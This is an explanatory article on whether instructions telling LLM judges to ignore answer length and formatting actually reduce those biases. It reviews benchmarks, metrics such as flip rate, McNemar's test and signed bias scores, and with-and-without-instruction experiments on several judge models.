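# Does Telling an LLM Judge to Ignore Length and Style Work?

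## What LLM judges are, how length and style sway them, and what the instruction says

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to grade text, usually another model's answer. Researchers and companies use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. But LLM judges also react to features that should not matter, such as an answer's length, its formatting, its place in the prompt and how certain it sounds. The simplest remedy is a debiasing instruction, a sentence in the judge's prompt telling it to ignore one of these features. The instruction takes a minute to write and adds almost nothing to the cost of a verdict, so if it worked reliably, there would be little reason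 to use anything more elaborate.

### What a judge does

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the context around it (mostly the prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. A debiasing instruction changes only $C$. It leaves the answers and the model unchanged, including any biases the model acquired in training.

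Most judges work in one of two ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparison requires many more judgments as models are added. They also noted that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to drift more when the judge model changes. Length and formatting can affect both methods, while the order of the answers can affect only comparisons.

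One use of LLM judges' verdicts is in benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and found that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a later benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline on 500 hard prompts. A team choosing between two models for a product can do the same with its own questions.

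Judges also produce training data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers replace human labels with a judge's choices between pairs of answers, then train a model to give the kind of answer the judge preferred. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the cost of a verdict at about 5 cents, against 75 cents for a human one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report a much lower cost for current LLM judges, between 31 cents and $7.28 per thousand verdicts. A judge's bias probably does the most damage in training, because a model trained on the verdicts of a judge that rewards padding can learn to pad.

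### Five biases

The table defines the five biases that matter most here. The examples for formatting, confidence and authority follow *The Judge Can Debias Itself* by Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), and the decimals come from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026).

| Bias | The judge favours an answer because | Answer that should win | Answer that a biased judge picks |
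|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity bias | it is longer, though the extra length adds nothing of value | 0.9 > 0.11. | After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9. |
| Formatting bias | it has headings, lists, markdown or LaTeX, though the content is the same or worse | Plain text: 200 bananas and 290 pears make 490 fruits. | Step headers, LaTeX and a boxed result: 290 fruits. |
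| Position bias | of where it stands in the prompt | In second place: 0.9 > 0.11. | In first place: 0.11 > 0.9. |
| Confidence bias | it sounds certain | Nothing in particular happens to hair and nails after death. | It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously. |
| Authority bias | it cites sources or institutions, even invented ones | Nothing much happens if a phone charges past 100%. | Sokolov et al. (2021) documented that phones die if charged past 100%. |

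In all of these examples the favoured answer is also wrong, which makes them easy to score but a bit misleading. A judge may pick the wrong decimal because it cannot compare decimals. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish bias from error. They call a judge biased when its verdict shifts systematically with an irrelevant feature while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A judge makes an error when it misjudges that quality for lack of knowledge or reasoning. A debiasing instruction can be expected to help only with bias.

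### How researchers first showed verbosity bias

Zheng and colleagues took 23 model answers from MT-Bench that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer better than the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). One padded answer, on molecular biology, contained items labelled "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased", yet GPT-3.5 still rated it more detailed and accurate than the original. The judges did pass an easier check, declaring a tie when shown two identical answers.

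The default prompt that Zheng and colleagues print for pairwise comparison contains the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." They don't mention a different prompt for the padded lists, so the two weaker judges presumably had this instruction when they failed 21 times out of 23. The test shows that the sentence was not enough for those two models, but it can't show whether the sentence helped at all, because there was no run without it. The test was also small and covered only one kind of answer.

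Saito and colleagues wanted a broader test than lists, so they generated 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, including one for a travel blog about Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always chose it when the gap in word count was large enough. They did not call this a bias, because the longer answers might have been better.

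For their second experiment they used a dataset of conversations in which people had already picked the more helpful of two. They then defined verbosity bias as a difference between two error rates, where an error is any disagreement with the human choice:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

A value of zero means that the judge disagrees with people equally often whether they preferred the shorter or the longer conversation. A positive value means that it favours length more than they do. GPT-4 scored 0.328, which means that it disagreed with people about 33 percentage points more often when they had preferred the shorter conversation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

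### When a preference for length is not a bias

People in that dataset also tended to prefer the longer option, and they had some reason to. An answer that covers four causes of a war is usually longer and better than one that covers two. Saito and colleagues argue that length should count when someone evaluates an answer, unlike gender or race, which should play no part in a decision. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) similarly split a judge's preference into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, toxicity and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length.

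A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be judging correctly. Calling it biased requires a standard for how much length should count, and the two experiments from 2023 use different ones. The padded-list experiment adds length without adding information, so it counts any preference for the longer version as bias. Saito and colleagues compare the judge with human choices, and they say that whether the longer answers are really more helpful doesn't matter for their purpose. The two standards can conflict. If people prefer padded answers, a judge that copies them perfectly has verbosity bias by the first standard but not by the second.

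This also matters for the instruction, because "ignore length" can mean either "give no credit for padding" or "give no credit for anything that makes an answer longer". Most people who write it want only the first.

### The biases in newer judges

The judges of 2023 are long out of date, but the biases remain. Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers twelve biases. They started with pairs of answers labeled by human preference and had a model rewrite both, so that the better answer lost the feature being tested and the worse one gained it. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. Removing the pairs that failed left 291 for length and 304 for formatting. They measure the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting.

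For length this share was 66.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 30.5% with o4-mini and 11.2% with Claude-3.7-Sonnet. For formatting, which they call beauty bias, the four strongest general-purpose judges lost between 12.2% and 22.1% of their correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues count length, position and formatting as the most persistent biases of all, although these are also among the oldest and most studied. (One reservation about the length figures is that shortening the better answer could also cost it some content, which the check may not always catch.)

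Lukassen and colleagues tested nine biases on more recent models. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, but they also gave the same prompts to seven LLM judges, five of them released in 2026. All seven judges were given the MT-Bench sentences telling them not to let the order or length of the responses influence them. The study counted how many verdicts per 100 changed when the prompt was altered, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was sent twice.

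- Swapping the two answers altered 37 verdicts per 100 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 with GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 with the five judges of 2026 (439 pairs). Position bias has nearly disappeared from these LLM judges. It is still there in all eight typed decision models, at 8 to 24 per 100.
- Padding the worse answer altered 16 verdicts per 100 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 3 with the 2026 judges (500 pairs on maths and science).
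- Padding the better answer altered 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 with the 2026 judges, nearly all of them *against* the padded answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had moved towards it.

The newest judges penalize padding, whereas the old ones rewarded it, even though the prompt tells them not to let length have any influence. Invented citations show a similar pattern. Adding one to the better answer changed 26 to 35 of every 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges, mostly against the answer with the citation. Neither reaction is clearly a fault, since redundant text does make an answer somewhat worse and distrust of a made-up source may be sound. However, a judge that follows the length instruction literally should not have changed its verdict at all in response to padding.

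Soumik (2026) reports a compatible result from five judge models. They preferred the concise answer when the other was padded, but in control pairs where one answer had been cut short, they identified the better answer with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. A judge that simply preferred shorter answers would have done badly on those pairs. Style bias was the largest bias Soumik measured, at 0.76 to 0.92, while position bias was at most 0.04.

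These results are mixed on length, since JudgeBiasBench still finds judges that wrongly prefer the longer answer. The models are about a year apart, which may explain most of the difference. It is also probably easier to notice that an answer repeats itself than that a long, fluent answer is worse than a terse one.

### Four kinds of instruction

Debiasing instructions come in four forms, and they ask quite different things of the judge.

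The vaguest instruction is a general appeal, such as "Be as objective as possible" in the MT-Bench prompts. It doesn't specify any feature to ignore, so the judge has to infer what would count as a failure to be objective. This is the only instruction against bias in the MT-Bench prompt for scoring a single answer. The sentence about length appears only in the prompts for comparing two answers.

A one-line ban names the feature. Besides the length sentence, the MT-Bench prompt for comparisons has one on order, which begins "Avoid any position biases" and goes on to require that the order of presentation "does not influence your decision". For order this is a clear request, because nothing about an answer's quality depends on its place in the prompt. The ban on length is harder to follow. To obey it, the judge has to estimate what its verdict would have been had the two answers been equally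 long, and the same prompt also asks it to consider "depth, creativity, and level of detail". More detail nearly always means more words. A judge has to reward the one while disregarding the other, with no guidance on where the line is. (The human voters who provided the comparison labels for MT-Bench saw almost the same text, so they faced the same puzzle.)

The bias-aware prompt is longer. It names and describes the bias and tells the judge not to be swayed by it. Yin and colleagues wrote one for each of seven biases, and four of them also tell the judge not to penalise an answer that lacks the feature, for instance one that is short or cites nothing. To follow such a prompt, the judge has to recognise how a particular bias is affecting its verdict and correct for it by the right amount.

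Finally, the positive form doesn't mention the unwanted feature and instead tells the judge what to base its verdict on, for example only factual correctness. When a question has a right answer, this is probably the easiest of the four forms to follow, since the judge can check the answer without working out how length or tone affects its verdict. The form is of little use for judging travel blogs about Hawaii, because there is no single correct answer and the level of detail is part of what makes one blog better than another.

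Real prompts mix these forms, which complicates any comparison of a judge "with" and "without" the instruction. The standard prompt that Yin and colleagues use as their baseline already tells the judge to focus on factual correctness and to "avoid any potential bias". Their experiments therefore measure the gain from a bias-aware prompt over one that already includes a positive form and a general appeal, not over a prompt with no debiasing instruction.

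## How to test whether the instruction works

The most direct test is to have a judge grade the same answers twice, adding the debiasing instruction the second time and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the verdicts shift in a consistent direction, the instruction caused the shift. Few experiments are this well controlled. Some change several sentences at once, and some have no run without the instruction. Others use only items on which a judge could score well just by favoring shorter answers.

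### The same items with and without the instruction

An LLM judge changes some of its verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. The temperature was set to zero, which should remove most randomness, but a second identical run changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was steadier in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). It judged 50 pairs ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of them, with a mean flip rate of 6.4% across all pairs.

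So if adding an instruction changes a fifth of the verdicts, the instruction may have done nothing. Yorke handles this by subtracting the disagreement between reruns:

$$\text{excess} = D(\text{with}, \text{without}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(\text{with}, \text{with}') + D(\text{without}, \text{without}')\right]$$

$D$ is the share of items whose outcome differs between two runs, and the prime marks a rerun of the same prompt. When Yorke replaced the default criteria with ones that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed. Reruns of the two prompts changed 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, so the new criteria changed 6.7 percentage points more than the average rerun. The overall score moved by only half a point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled.

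Rewording a prompt can also change verdicts, even when the request stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same requests in different words and found that, on all four tasks, their verdicts were less consistent across wordings than when the wording stayed the same. A careful experiment would therefore add a third prompt containing a harmless sentence about as long as the debiasing instruction. If that sentence changes the verdicts as much as the instruction does, the instruction's content probably isn't responsible.

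Longer instructions also introduce other changes. Yin and colleagues' bias-aware prompt for verbosity warns the judge about long answers, but it also limits the judgment to whether the final mathematical answer is correct, a narrower criterion than the factual correctness in their baseline prompt. Any gain could come from the warning, the narrower criterion or both.

### A grader that always carries the instruction

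Many studies never test the judge without the instruction. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. Two models graded 60 student answers and 180 rewritten versions of them, and every prompt told the model not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. The difference in score between an original and its rewritten versions is the bias that remains with the instruction in place.

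Like the padded lists of Zheng and colleagues, this design can show that an instruction is insufficient, but not whether it helps. If a one-point gap remains, the gap without the instruction might have been three points, or it might also have been one. A gap of zero would be equally hard to interpret, because the model may never have had the bias. Still, someone who already uses such a prompt mostly needs to know how much bias is left, and the design can measure that.

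### Which pairs to use

The best way to isolate the effect of length or formatting is to compare pairs of answers that have the same content and differ only in that feature. The right verdict is a tie, so a consistent preference for either length or format is a bias. However, padding is rarely quite neutral, and these pairs are close calls by design, which makes the judge's verdicts less stable. In Yorke's reruns, the outcome changed for 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exactly even, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins.

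The second option is to attach the feature to a wrong answer. Yin and colleagues did this for formatting, confidence and authority, with 500 items for each. They had a Llama model add the feature to the incorrect answer and remove it from the correct one, randomised which came first, and checked 50 examples of each type by hand. Because one answer is wrong, nobody has to decide how much credit a heading deserves. But a judge can get a perfect score on these items by always choosing the plainer answer, even if it can't do the maths. A debiasing instruction that biases the judge against formatting would therefore look like a complete success.

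Control pairs, in which the longer or better-formatted answer is the better one, catch a judge that now simply penalizes length or formatting. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests judges that read images as well as text in both directions. In some pairs the long chain of reasoning is correct and the short one is incorrect, and in others the reverse is true. It also includes an extreme case, in which the correct option is little more than "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a long, persuasive argument.

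### The measures

The signed bias score summarises verdicts on content-matched pairs:

$$B = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n}$$

Here $n_{+}$ is the number of verdicts for the answer with the feature, $n_{-}$ is the number for the answer without it, and $n$ is the total number of verdicts, including ties. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1, and one that always picks the shorter answer scores -1. A score of zero can mean that the judge called every pair a tie, or that it picked the longer answer half the time and the shorter one half the time, so the tie rate is worth reporting alongside the score.

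Accuracy on biased items is the share of items on which the judge picks the correct answer when the wrong one has the attractive feature. If the test also has items where the correct answer has the feature, testers can compare the two accuracies. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus accuracy when the shorter answer is correct. Saito and colleagues used the same quantity in 2023, expressed as a difference in error rates.

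The flip rate, which Zhou and colleagues used for JudgeBiasBench, can be written as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts right before}}$$

This excludes most of the judge's ordinary errors but still counts unstable verdicts. Across all twelve biases, Claude-3.7-Sonnet had a flip rate of 10.2%, from 384 verdicts that went from right to wrong, but another 291 went from wrong to right. The net loss was 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, so its flip rate mostly reflects bias. Zhou and colleagues report both counts, which makes this check possible. If a study reports only the flip rate, a stable judge can look better than a less stable one that is equally unbiased.

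Order consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer after the two swap places. It is a natural measure of position bias, but it can miss length bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. A low value is ambiguous, since the judge might favour the first answer or have no clear preference. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, separates these cases with three measures: repetition stability (whether the judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt), position consistency, and preference fairness (whether the inconsistent verdicts lean towards one position).

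Human agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a human grader reach the same verdict. It comes closest to what most users want, and it works on natural answers that nobody has rewritten. But a raw percentage can flatter a lenient judge. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's advice to use chance-corrected measures instead. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

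$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If 90% of the answers in a test set are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time and has a kappa of zero.

Human choices may themselves follow length and style, and kappa doesn't correct for this. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. An instruction that stops a judge from using those surface features could therefore lower its agreement with people while making its verdicts better. In RewardBench, a benchmark for the models that supply rewards in training, the better answer is the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, because the benchmark's designers had tried to control for length.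 An instruction that pushes a judge too far towards short answers could improve its accuracy there even if it makes the judge's verdicts worse in general.

### The paired test

Since the judge sees the same items under both prompts, most of the verdicts will be the same, and only the ones that differ carry information about the instruction. McNemar's test uses just these. Let $b$ be the number of items the judge gets right without the instruction and wrong with it, and $c$ the number it gets wrong without and right with it. If the instruction has no effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The test statistic is

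$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

which exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of cases when there is no real effect. Unstable verdicts add to both $b$ and $c$, so they make an effect harder to detect but don't create one, which is a clear advantage over counting flips. When $b + c$ is below 25 the formula becomes unreliable. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) then uses the exact version, which treats each differing item as a coin toss.

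The more familiar comparison of two percentages assumes two separate sets of items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which ran three prompts over the same documents, describes it as both invalid and less powerful for such data. (For three or more prompts, the audit first runs Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test.)

The smallest effect the test can detect depends on the number of items and on how often the two conditions agree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), estimates that with 400 items from MT-Bench, an improvement must be about 4 to 5 percentage points to be reliably detected. Many experiments on debiasing instructions use fewer items, so the instruction may have a modest effect even when they find no difference.

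### Soumik's dataset as a model

Soumik's study combines most of these ideas. It compares remedies such as rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, and none of them is a bare debiasing instruction, but its dataset would suit a test of the instruction very well. It includes:

- 50 padded pairs, with an answer averaging 64 words against an expanded version averaging 178. The right verdict is a tie.
- 25 truncation controls, with a full answer averaging 485 words against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The full answer should win.
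- 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, judged in both orders.

The table gives the scores with a minimal prompt. The markdown score is the average over five topics and both orders, and the last column covers a subset of 30 pairs that people also judged.

| Judge | Length score on padded pairs | Accuracy on truncation controls | Markdown score | Markdown chosen (30 pairs) |
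|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | 0.96 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | 1.00 | +0.68 | 83% |

Two people, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference but not with a rate anywhere near 97%. Zero is therefore a reasonable but uncertain target for the markdown score. The right target may also vary by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for maths questions, while for creative writing Claude favoured neither format and GPT-4o tended to choose prose (-0.45). Headings and code blocks probably do help in a technical answer,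 and an instruction to ignore formatting would tell the judge to give no credit for that help.

These scores are from the revised version of the paper. In the first version, all five judges preferred the *shorter* answer on the padded pairs (-0.20 to -0.76), and every markdown score was at least 0.76. Both sets of figures changed because of how Soumik had arranged the answers. Markdown always came first, so the score mixed a preference for markdown with any preference for the first answer. The length score was the verdicts for the first answer minus those for the second, which assumed that the first was longer. In 16 of the 50 pairs it wasn't, because the model asked to expand an answer had made it shorter. In the revised version, Soumik works out which answer is longer before scoring.

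The paper's summary describes the judges as having a "conciseness preference", but in its own length-aware scores, three of the five judges lean towards the longer answer, two of them strongly.

Much of the apparent preference for length may come from the 16 pairs in which the expansion failed, so a new test should leave those pairs out. The new scoring reverses the sign of only those 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from -0.24 to +0.40, the change one would expect if the longer answer had won all 16. The same calculation gives 16 for Claude and Llama, 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 5 for GPT-4o. On the 34 pairs with real padding, this leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro close to neutral (a net 4 verdicts for the longer answer) and Claude strongly in favour of the shorter one (a net 22). These figures are rough because Soumik seems to have rerun the judges between versions.

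### What 50 pairs can establish

Claude's score of -0.12 means that the shorter answer won six more pairs than the longer one. If there were no ties, the split was 28 to 22, which a fair coin would match or exceed in about half of all sets of 50 tosses. The standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{+} + n_{-})/n - B^2}{n}}$$

or 0.14 in this case, so the 95% interval runs from about -0.40 to +0.16. Ties narrow it a little. With 24 ties and a split of 16 to 10, it would run from -0.32 to +0.08. Only if 44 pairs were ties and the shorter answer won all of the other six would the score be distinguishable from zero. So the data are compatible with a fairly strong preference for short answers, with none, and with a slight preference for long ones.

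For an observed score of -0.12, the interval would exclude zero only with about 260 pairs without ties. With 50 such pairs, the score has to be at least around 0.3 in either direction. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough, Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 probably isn't, and GPT-4o's is far too small. A test with 50 pairs could easily miss the effect of an instruction that moved a judge from +0.12 to -0.12.

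The 25 truncation controls are weaker still. By the Wilson interval that Zhou and colleagues use, even a judge that gets all 25 right could have a true accuracy as low as 87%. For Llama's 22 out of 25, the interval is 70% to 96%. These controls can detect a judge that starts rejecting complete answers wholesale, but they would often miss a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points.

### An invented example

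Suppose a team tests a one-line ban on length with Soumik's design. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Padded pairs: longer wins / shorter wins / tie | 32 / 12 / 6 | 20 / 20 / 10 |
| Signed bias score | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Truncation controls judged correctly | 24 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

A team that ran only the padded pairs would report, based on the signed score, that the instruction eliminated verbosity bias. But on the controls, the judge now prefers an answer with more than half its content missing about a third of the time. If nine controls went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 25 pairs. The judge has begun to discount length in general, even when the longer answer says more. This overcorrection is probably more harmful than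 the original bias, because choosing wrongly between two versions of the same content does little harm, while rejecting a complete answer in favour of a fragment is a real mistake.

The score of zero also overstates the improvement. The judge still picks a winner in 40 of the 50 padded pairs, although both answers in each pair have the same content. It no longer favours either version on average, but it is not much better at recognising that the padding adds nothing.

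Chen and colleagues give a general argument for why no single number can show whether the instruction works. They measure how often a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and how often it changes after an edit that should. Neither rate constrains the other. A judge that returns the same verdict for every input scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, and any average that weights the two equally gives it the same score as a judge that changes its verdict after every edit. When they tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, the verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have.

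They also point out that a judge can trade one quantity for the other by moving its threshold. The invented instruction may have done this. To check, the team could take numerical scores from the judge without the instruction and subtract a fixed penalty per word, chosen so that the padded pairs balance. If accuracy on the controls also falls to 16 of 25, the instruction did no better than the length penalty.

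## Experiments with and without the instruction on length and formatting

Few studies have run the same judge on the same items with and without a debiasing instruction about length or formatting. In the most direct recent one, Yin and colleagues at Capital One tested three judges on 500 items per bias. Their bias-aware prompt made no measurable difference for length or formatting. A 2023 experiment found clear gains, but its prompt mostly described what the judge should look for, not what it should ignore.

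The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight model from OpenAI) and Gemma 4 26B (a smaller open-weight model from Google). All ran at temperature zero with their default reasoning.

### The items and the two prompts

Yang, Bao and colleagues built the verbosity items for *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The correct option is only the final number, while the wrong option is a full worked solution from Gemma-2B-it, a small model that is bad at these problems. The correct options average 2 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and the wrong ones 139. In one item, children join and leave a group chasing an ice cream truck. The correct option is "25", and the wrong one lists five steps and ends with "Final answer: 5".

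This is an extreme case of a length difference, and it doesn't test only length. A bare "25" contains no reasoning to check, so the judge has to solve the problem itself. If it doesn't, it can judge only by appearances, and choosing the answer that shows its working is a reasonable guess. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of each item in which the correct option kept its working. On average, the eight judges went from right to wrong on 31.3% of the items when that option was cut to just the number. Some of that is verbosity bias, and some is probably judges failing to do the calculation without the working in front of them.

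The formatting items have less of this problem because both options show their working. They come from MR-GSM8K, a benchmark of worked solutions to similar maths questions. The Llama model that formatted the wrong solutions was instructed to put every number and operation into LaTeX, label each step, box the final answer and leave the errors unchanged. The correct solutions were in plain text.

Yin and colleagues' standard prompt gives the judge two rules, on factual correctness and objectivity, and doesn't allow it to declare a tie or explain its choice.

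The bias-aware prompt for verbosity replaces those rules with four longer ones. It describes the bias, then states that a concise right answer beats a verbose wrong one. It tells the judge not to penalise brevity or reward extra working, and to look only at the final mathematical answer. The formatting version has the same structure. It lists LaTeX, step headers and boxed answers as things that can mislead, adds that a messy plain-text answer may still be right, and tells the judge to grade the maths and not the presentation.

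### What changed

The table converts the published accuracies into items. Its last column gives the smallest p-value that the totals allow.

| Bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Bias-aware prompt | Change in items | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Claude Opus 4.6 | .940 (470) | .952 (476) | +6 | 0.03 |
| Verbosity | gpt-oss-120b | .950 (475) | .944 (472) | -3 | 0.25 |
| Verbosity | Gemma 4 26B | .764 (382) | .754 (377) | -5 | 0.06 |
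| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | .976 (488) | .968 (484) | -4 | 0.13 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | .952 (476) | .946 (473) | -3 | 0.25 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | .912 (456) | .908 (454) | -2 | 0.50 |

Accuracy was lower with the bias-aware prompt in five of the six comparisons. Over all 3,000 pairs of verdicts, the judges got 11 fewer items right with that prompt.

McNemar's test needs the number of items that changed in each direction, and the paper gives only totals. But the totals still put a limit on the result. If accuracy changed by $d$ items, the strongest possible evidence is that exactly $|d|$ items changed, all in the same direction. The exact test then gives

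$$p_{\min} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{|d|}$$

Any items that changed the other way weaken the evidence. Five of the six comparisons therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, whatever the individual verdicts were. Claude's gain on verbosity can reach it only if the new prompt fixed six items and broke none. With seven fixed and one broken, p is 0.07. Even the best case would be weak evidence, since one p-value of 0.03 among six comparisons isn't very surprising if the new prompt has no effect.

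A control experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of the noise. Yin and colleagues apparently reran their second-pass method on Claude with nearly the same prompt, and the results differed from the main experiment's by 0 to 4 items out of 500, depending on the bias. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than that.

The three drops on formatting total 9 items, which makes them slightly stronger evidence together than separately. If the new prompt fixed at most 4 items across the three judges, and therefore broke at most 13, the combined p-value would be below 0.05. But this calculation treats the judges' verdicts as independent, though all three saw the same 500 items, and it requires the verdicts to be very stable. It seems more likely that the formatting prompt had no effect than that it did harm.

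The paper's abstract reports that bias-aware prompting "yields consistent improvements". Across all seven biases, the score rose in 13 of 21 comparisons, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 1. In the six comparisons for length and formatting, it rose in one. The abstract's description fits some of the other biases better, above all authority bias, where accuracy rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. The paper's discussion first says that bias-aware prompting excels when answers are of mixed length, but then lists verbosity and formatting as biases for which a static alert is insufficient, and the results support the second statement.

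### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

For two of the judges, the experiment mainly shows that there was little bias to remove on this kind of item. With the standard prompt, Claude got only 30 verbosity items and 12 formatting items wrong, and gpt-oss-120b got 25 verbosity items and 24 formatting items wrong. An instruction that halved Claude's formatting errors would have corrected 6 items, which is about the size of the noise.

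Gemma on verbosity is the informative case because it started with 118 errors. If a fifth of its verdicts differed between the two prompts, which is a high figure for questions with a right answer, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would run from -4.9 to +2.9 percentage points. If a tenth differed, it would run from -3.8 to +1.8. An instruction that removed a quarter of Gemma's errors would have raised accuracy by 5.9 points, which should have been detectable in this experiment.

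The design was also generous to the instruction, since a judge that had simply turned against length would have scored higher, and the narrower criterion in the bias-aware prompt could have helped by itself. Accuracy still didn't rise, so the warning neither removed much of the bias nor pushed the judges noticeably towards short answers. (It does tell them not to penalise an answer for being short, but gives no matching protection to long ones.)

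From the items, I think a warning works on invented citations but not on length because many of the verbosity mistakes are not pure bias, in the sense used earlier. If a judge hasn't worked out how many children are following the truck, telling it that long answers can be wrong doesn't help it decide whether this one is. With a false claim about charging phones, the judge may well know the truth already and only need a reason to trust it over the citation. Another round of work on the items did help with verbosity. A second pass raised Claude from 470 correct items to 493 and Gemma from 382 to 458, so the errors were not beyond the judges' ability.

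The baseline prompt already asks for objectivity and correctness. Adding an instruction might help more if the prompt only asked "Which answer is better?", but much of that gain could come from the request to judge correctness.

### The same items with an older judge

Weaker judges might need the warning even if strong ones don't. Yang and colleagues had already tried an instruction on the same kind of verbosity items with Llama-3.1-70B, which had far more room to improve. They told the judge to be objective and focus on mathematical correctness, and added that length "should NOT affect your judgment" because longer responses are not necessarily better. This is close to the one-line instruction that many people use.

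Accuracy rose from .562 to .576, or from 281 correct items to 288. By the same reasoning as before, this gain is statistically significant only if the prompt turned at most one correct verdict into a wrong one. If a fifth of the verdicts differed between the prompts, the confidence interval for the gain would run from -2.5 to +5.3 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. Most of the judge's original 219 mistakes were fixable, though, since feedback from a separately trained bias detector raised the same judge's accuracy to .940.

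Four judges have now been tested on these verbosity items with and without a warning about length, and the warning changed their scores by +7, +6, -3 and -5 items out of 500. Their accuracy without the warning ranged from 56% to 95%, so a ceiling can't easily explain the lack of effect.

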